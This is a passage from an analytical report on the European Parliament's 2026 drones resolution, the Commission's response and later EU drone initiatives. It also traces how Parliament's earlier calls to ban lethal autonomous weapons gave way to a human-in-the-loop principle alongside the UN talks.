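The resolution warns that fully autonomous drones, once on the battlefield, would "significantly complicate matters" for military and civil planners, with the risk of autonomous swarms, deep strikes and targeted assassinations. It also encourages civil defence planners to prepare for attacks like Spiderweb from inside their own countries.

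So Parliament wants Europe to develop some of the abilities that it fears in enemy hands. These positions can be consistent, since armies may need autonomous interceptors to stop an autonomous swarm. But the warning comes with no request and doesn't specify which kinds of autonomy Europe should avoid developing. Only the next paragraph sets a limit, by asking member states to follow international law and keep a human in the loop.

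### Does the resolution set priorities?

The resolution's 327 paragraphs give governments little help in deciding where to start, and some requests appear twice. Parliament asks in two places, in almost the same words, for an EU drones package, which it had already wanted in March 2025. A paragraph on protecting drones against jamming is also repeated.

A few requests have a timetable. Parliament wants a six-month pilot and a two-year programme for the combat units, and a network of specialised drone centres by 2027. None of the requests comes with a cost estimate, and some of them conflict. In one paragraph, Parliament asks for funding to depend "exclusively" on efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance. In others, it asks for a geographical balance in the benefits, and for higher scores for joint purchases that represent member states more evenly.

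After the plenary vote, Pozņaks said that the EU already had the necessary instruments but had to use them in a targeted way. If he is right, a long list of changes to existing programmes could be more practical than one big new scheme, which partly answers this objection. The ECR Group's description of the text as a "strategic roadmap" is harder to defend, because a roadmap needs an order of steps. The report's breadth may still have helped it win votes, since it offers something to most regions and to firms of every size.

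### The Commission's answer and what followed

The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on drones* responds to 31 of the 327 paragraphs by number. It leaves out some of the others because Parliament had addressed them to governments or the European Defence Agency. But it also doesn't address Parliament's requests that the Commission itself help launch the pilot, devise the two-year programme and promote AI for drones. Its closest reference to AI is a remark that small firms can get research money for areas like "autonomous flight".

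Where the Commission responded, it mostly pointed to work already under way. It published its Action Plan on Drone and Counter-Drone Security on 11 February 2026, twenty days after the plenary vote. The Commission says it considered Parliament's priorities while preparing the plan. This is possible because SEDE had finished its report in December, but both institutions were also reacting to the same drone incursions.

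The Commission calls the plan a civilian contribution to its defence initiatives. It includes stress tests for critical infrastructure, a joint effort to deploy counter-drone systems at those sites, and support for detecting drones through 5G networks. It also turns an existing Commission laboratory into an EU Counter-Drone Centre of Excellence. Parliament had asked for a joint centre with NATO in a front-line state, which would have had a more military purpose. The Commission also cited the plan in reply to Parliament's request for a regulation on civilian and military drone use, but an action plan does not have the legal force of a regulation.

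AGILE, which the Commission proposed on 25 March 2026, is closer to what Parliament wanted on purchasing. The instrument is meant to get affordable, innovative products to armed forces quickly. In its reply, the Commission was more cautious about foreign parts. It promised to enforce EDIP's 35% limit but also stressed the need to balance member states' immediate needs against long-term autonomy.

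The largest sum in the reply is €7 billion in SAFE loans, which member states' plans provisionally allocate to drones and counter-drone systems. This is nearly five times EDIP's whole budget.

In a June debate reported in Agence Europe's *MEPs call for more European action against drone incursions*, the Romanian Socialist Victor Negrescu called for a European early-warning system and EU money to protect critical infrastructure, both of which the January resolution had already requested. Pozņaks called for further measures against Russia.

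The European Drone Defence Initiative, which grew out of the drone wall, advanced further in the autumn. On 28 September the Council approved five European Defence Projects of Common Interest, one of them on drones, according to The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security* (2026). The Commission had named four, and the fifth appears to be maritime and seabed defence. Approval makes the projects eligible for EDIP money, which will support their initial deployment. Finished systems may take much longer. Only a third of the EU's counter-drone programmes will deliver by 2030, according to a leaked report covered in Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026).

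Cooperation with Ukraine has also become more formal with the EU-Ukraine Drone Alliance, an industry-led group with 18 founding members that first met in September. Andrius Kubilius, the defence commissioner, called for design cycles "in weeks, not months", according to The Brussels Times' *EU and Ukraine join forces to fast-track drone defence innovation* (2026).

The Brussels Times' *EU-Ukraine drone alliance ramps up efforts to counter evolving battlefield threats* (2026) reported that the working groups had not begun by the second board meeting in November. That was nearly ten months after the resolution, enough time for one to three of the innovation cycles that Parliament attributes to Russia and China. The Alliance is now inviting component suppliers and software companies to join by 15 January 2027, according to Loupia's *L’UE lance l’Alliance des drones UE‑Ukraine* (2026).

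## What happened to the call to ban autonomous weapons?

Parliament called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, 2018 and 2021. Its two main defence texts since the 2024 election, the White Paper resolution and the drones resolution, neither repeat nor withdraw that call. In the drones resolution, Parliament asks governments to keep a human in the loop, which would rule out many of the same weapons, but it does not request a ban or a treaty. The only binding part of the old position is a rule about what EU defence money can pay for.

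### The earlier resolutions

| Resolution | Main request on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones, February 2014 | A ban on developing, producing and using them | 534 | 49 | 27 |
| Autonomous weapon systems, September 2018 | A common EU position and talks on a treaty to prohibit them | 566 | 47 | 73 |
| Civil and military AI, January 2021 | An EU strategy against them and a ban on "killer robots" | 364 | 274 | 52 |

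The 2014 resolution was mainly about remotely piloted drones, particularly those the United States used to kill suspected terrorists. Members wanted governments to oppose unlawful targeted killings and to bring armed drones under arms control agreements. In a single clause, they also called for a ban on "the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons" that can strike without human intervention.

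The 2018 resolution dealt only with autonomous weapons. Parliament wanted the High Representative and the governments to agree on a common position before a UN meeting in Geneva that November. They were then to work towards negotiations on a "legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapon systems". The common position had to ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions, such as selecting and attacking targets.

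Parliament's call for a ban excluded weapons that fire by themselves to defend troops, ships or civilians against fast-moving threats such as missiles. However, Parliament wanted a person to decide before any attack on an aircraft with people on board.

The 2021 resolution also covered civilian uses of AI, such as health care and justice. On weapons, it repeated the earlier position that a human must make the decision to select a target and use lethal force. The share of voting members in favour fell from 83% in 2018 to 53% in 2021. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine cannot explain the fall, because it came a year later. The vote is also a poor measure of support for a ban, because members were voting on a whole report, and because its rapporteur, Gilles Lebreton, belonged to the French National Rally, a party that many other members avoid working with.

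The call for a ban was Parliament's policy, and SEDE had little formal part in making it. Political groups tabled the 2014 and 2018 texts directly in plenary. The Committee on Legal Affairs wrote the 2021 report, with an opinion from AFET, SEDE's parent committee.

### The rule on EU money

Parliament got a binding rule into the 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund. The Fund may not support the development of lethal autonomous weapons that carry out strikes against humans "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions". It may still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

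The rule is narrow. It requires only that human control be possible, so a weapon might qualify even if its operator can switch off the step of approving each target. It also covers only strikes against humans, so software that finds and destroys enemy drones on its own is outside the rule, even without the exception for defensive countermeasures. A drone that hunts trucks is a harder case, because most trucks have a driver, but its maker could argue that the target is the vehicle.

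The rule applies only to the Fund's money, so a government can still use its national budget to pay for a weapon that the Fund has refused to finance.

EDIP appears to carry over the same test. This would extend the test from research and development to production and joint purchasing, and SEDE would have helped negotiate that extension.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. International law, including the rules that protect civilians in war, applies to autonomous weapons, but there is still no treaty specifically about them.

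### The silence of March 2025

The White Paper resolution does not mention autonomous weapons. Five groups agreed on that text, but each of Parliament's eight groups had first tabled its own draft, and these drafts are better evidence of what each group cared about.

The Patriots for Europe's motion mentioned autonomous weapons but did not seek to restrict them. It noted the growing importance of AI in developing them, praised Ukraine's and Israel's advances, and called on member states to "accelerate the development of AI capabilities". It also objected that the AI Act creates uncertainty for products with both civilian and military uses. This objection has some merit, since the Act exempts only systems that are exclusively for military or security purposes.

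Neither the Greens nor The Left defended the ban. In its motion, The Left called for new arms control treaties in general, a Commission department for disarmament, and signature of the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but did not name autonomous weapons. The Greens did not mention them in their motion either, and proposed that the EU establish a "multi-type drone force". Among the other groups, the EPP wanted much more investment in AI and robotics, Renew listed drones and AI as fields for joint projects, and Europe of Sovereign Nations left the subject out.

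Three weeks later, on 2 April 2025, the European Parliament adopted its annual resolution on the common security and defence policy, based on a report by AFET. The preamble cites eleven of Parliament's earlier positions, but not its resolutions of 2014, 2018 or 2021. It does cite the peace and security chapter of the Pact for the Future, a 2024 UN agreement in which governments promised to press ahead with talks on lethal autonomous weapons. A preamble is weak evidence of what Parliament wants, so although the ban is missing from the White Paper and drones resolutions, Parliament has not necessarily stopped asking for it.

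### A human in the loop instead of a ban

The European Parliament returned to the subject in paragraph 180 of its drones resolution, asking member states to ensure that international law strictly governs the development and deployment of new weapons, including drones with autonomous capabilities. It also asked them to apply a "human-in-the-loop principle to ensure meaningful human control over lethal force".

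In one respect this is stricter than the 2018 resolution, which left open what form human control should take. If a person must approve every lethal attack, a drone that finds and strikes an occupied truck by itself is unacceptable, even if a commander carefully chose the area and the type of target. But the paragraph also implies that having a human in the loop guarantees meaningful control, which a rushed approval would not provide.

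The instrument is much weaker because each government would apply the principle to itself, without a treaty or any outside check. The preamble cites recommendations from the UN's disarmament office on lethal autonomous weapons, and Parliament had the resolution sent to the UN Secretary-General but did not ask for UN negotiations. The preamble also cites six of Parliament's own resolutions, again leaving out the three that called for a ban.

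A few other paragraphs contain safeguards:

- Paragraph 91 asks the Commission for a binding EU framework for military drone operations, which would clarify rules of engagement and "ethical safeguards".
- Paragraph 139 wants member states to harmonise their rules for using offensive drones, in full compliance with international humanitarian law.
- Paragraph 269 supports using AI to coordinate many platforms in real time "while ensuring human oversight".
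- Paragraph 288 calls for a framework on the responsible use of technologies in defence, with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights.

The binding framework would be the most significant of these but also the least likely, because the treaties rule out legislation on defence policy itself. The framework on responsible use would deal with harm to civilians, data protection and accountability, but Parliament did not list human control among its subjects. This framework would belong to the common security and defence policy, so it might not cover what national armies do outside EU missions. Human oversight could mean only that a person watches the system and can intervene, without having to approve each attack.

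The Commission did not respond to any of these four paragraphs or to paragraph 180. Its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* summarises the resolution without mentioning human control or ethics. The silence on paragraph 180 is understandable because Parliament had addressed it to governments, but Parliament wanted the binding framework from the Commission. The reply does promise a joint civil-military framework for drones in shared airspace, which would cover a small part of the request.

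The Commission came closest in its answer to paragraph 188, where Parliament had asked for a public education campaign on responsible use and legal accountability, with the stated aim to "build legitimacy and ensure political support for drone expansion". The Commission replied that it already informs the public about its defence policy, partly to ensure democratic accountability, but it did not mention legal accountability.

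### Does the rest of the resolution fit?

Several of the resolution's other requests are hard to reconcile with keeping a human in the loop, though some of the conflicts are smaller than they look.

Paragraph 57 recommends that armies include "drone strike teams with autonomous decision cycles" in their brigades. This could mean that the teams choose their own targets without asking a higher headquarters, or that their drones choose the targets. The first reading is more likely, because the paragraph is about teams of people and the one before it praises Ukraine for giving platoons control over their own drones. That reading does not conflict with keeping a human in the loop, since a person would still approve strikes, even if that person were a sergeant rather than a general.

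The second reading is possible because the European Parliament often uses "autonomous" for machines elsewhere, as in "fully autonomous drones". If it meant that here, Parliament would be recommending in paragraph 57 what it tells governments to prevent in paragraph 180. A government that wanted such weapons could quote paragraph 57 in its favour, which a few extra words would have prevented.

In paragraph 134, Parliament calls for funding for drones and counter-drone systems to depend "exclusively" on efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance. Taken literally, this would not allow funders to reject a weapon because it lacks human control, as the European Defence Fund must. But the heading above the paragraph mentions "ESG conditionality" (environmental, social and governance conditions on finance), so Parliament was probably thinking of sustainability rules that make it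 harder for arms companies to get funding. In any case, a resolution cannot override the Fund's regulation.

Paragraph 248 says that drone operators need secure ranges and live-fire exercises to train in "autonomous targeting". Training is compatible with human control and may be necessary for it, because operators who do not know how the software makes mistakes cannot supervise it well. But the paragraph does not say whether operators should practise approving targets, rejecting them, or only launching the drones.

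The most serious conflict is technical. Parliament wants drones that keep working under jamming, but approving an attack normally requires the radio link that jamming cuts. If a soldier chose the target before losing contact, the drone can finish the attack and still satisfy paragraph 180. If the drone has not yet found a target, it has to give up or attack without approval. A fibre-optic cable would preserve the link, but only as far as the cable reaches. An army that follows paragraph 180 must therefore accept that some of its drones will return without striking or not return at all, which the resolution does not acknowledge.

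### Why did the call fade?

Parliament has not explained the change, so any account of it has to rest on indirect evidence.

The war in Ukraine is the most obvious explanation. The EPP's motion of March 2025 pointed to the threat of a Russian attack and urged Europe to "do the utmost to improve European military capacities". The drones resolution praises the autonomous technology in Ukraine's Spiderweb attack. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because of Russia, so they are unlikely to be enthusiastic about a new ban on autonomous weapons.

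Supporters of a ban draw the opposite conclusion from modern warfare. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called machines that can kill without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and wants international law to prohibit them. Such weapons could also spread quickly, because software is easy to copy. The drones resolution partly reflects this concern in its warnings about autonomous swarms and targeted assassinations.

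The disagreement is largely about whether a treaty would restrain Russia. If it didn't, a ban could leave Europe's armies at a disadvantage. But Europe might gain from a treaty even without Russia's signature if it made autonomous weapons harder to buy and more shameful to use.

The 2024 election is a weaker explanation. It strengthened the groups to the right of the EPP, and one of them, the ECR, supplied the rapporteur on drones. But it cannot explain why the Greens and The Left did not call for a ban in their own motions on the White Paper, where they had nothing to lose by doing so. The omission suggests that a ban had become less of a priority even for the groups most likely to support it.

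Parliament may also have come to rely on funding rules instead of a treaty. The 2018 resolution linked autonomous weapons to EU defence programmes, and the Fund's regulation turned part of it into law. But Parliament called for a ban again in January 2021, when the funding rule was nearly complete, so it evidently did not see the rule as a substitute for a ban. The rule also covers only a tiny part of Europe's weapons spending.

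Finally, the wording may be a compromise between political groups, since supporters of a ban and supporters of more military AI can both vote for keeping a human in the loop. Most Greens backed the drones resolution, while The Left largely opposed it. That would fit such a compromise, but the Greens may have voted for other reasons, such as support for Ukraine.

The war is probably the main explanation, because it accounts for both the left's silence and the right's enthusiasm. It may have made a call for a ban look naive, or left less time for one.

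### The UN talks

While Parliament's interest faded, governments kept discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. These talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a result. But support for action is broad. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution to continue work on the subject. Guterres had asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

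They did not manage that, but on 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

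This is part of what Parliament wanted in 2018, since drafting can begin but nobody has committed to a prohibition. If the experts keep to their timetable, they will finish in late 2028, ten years after Parliament asked for negotiations on a treaty.
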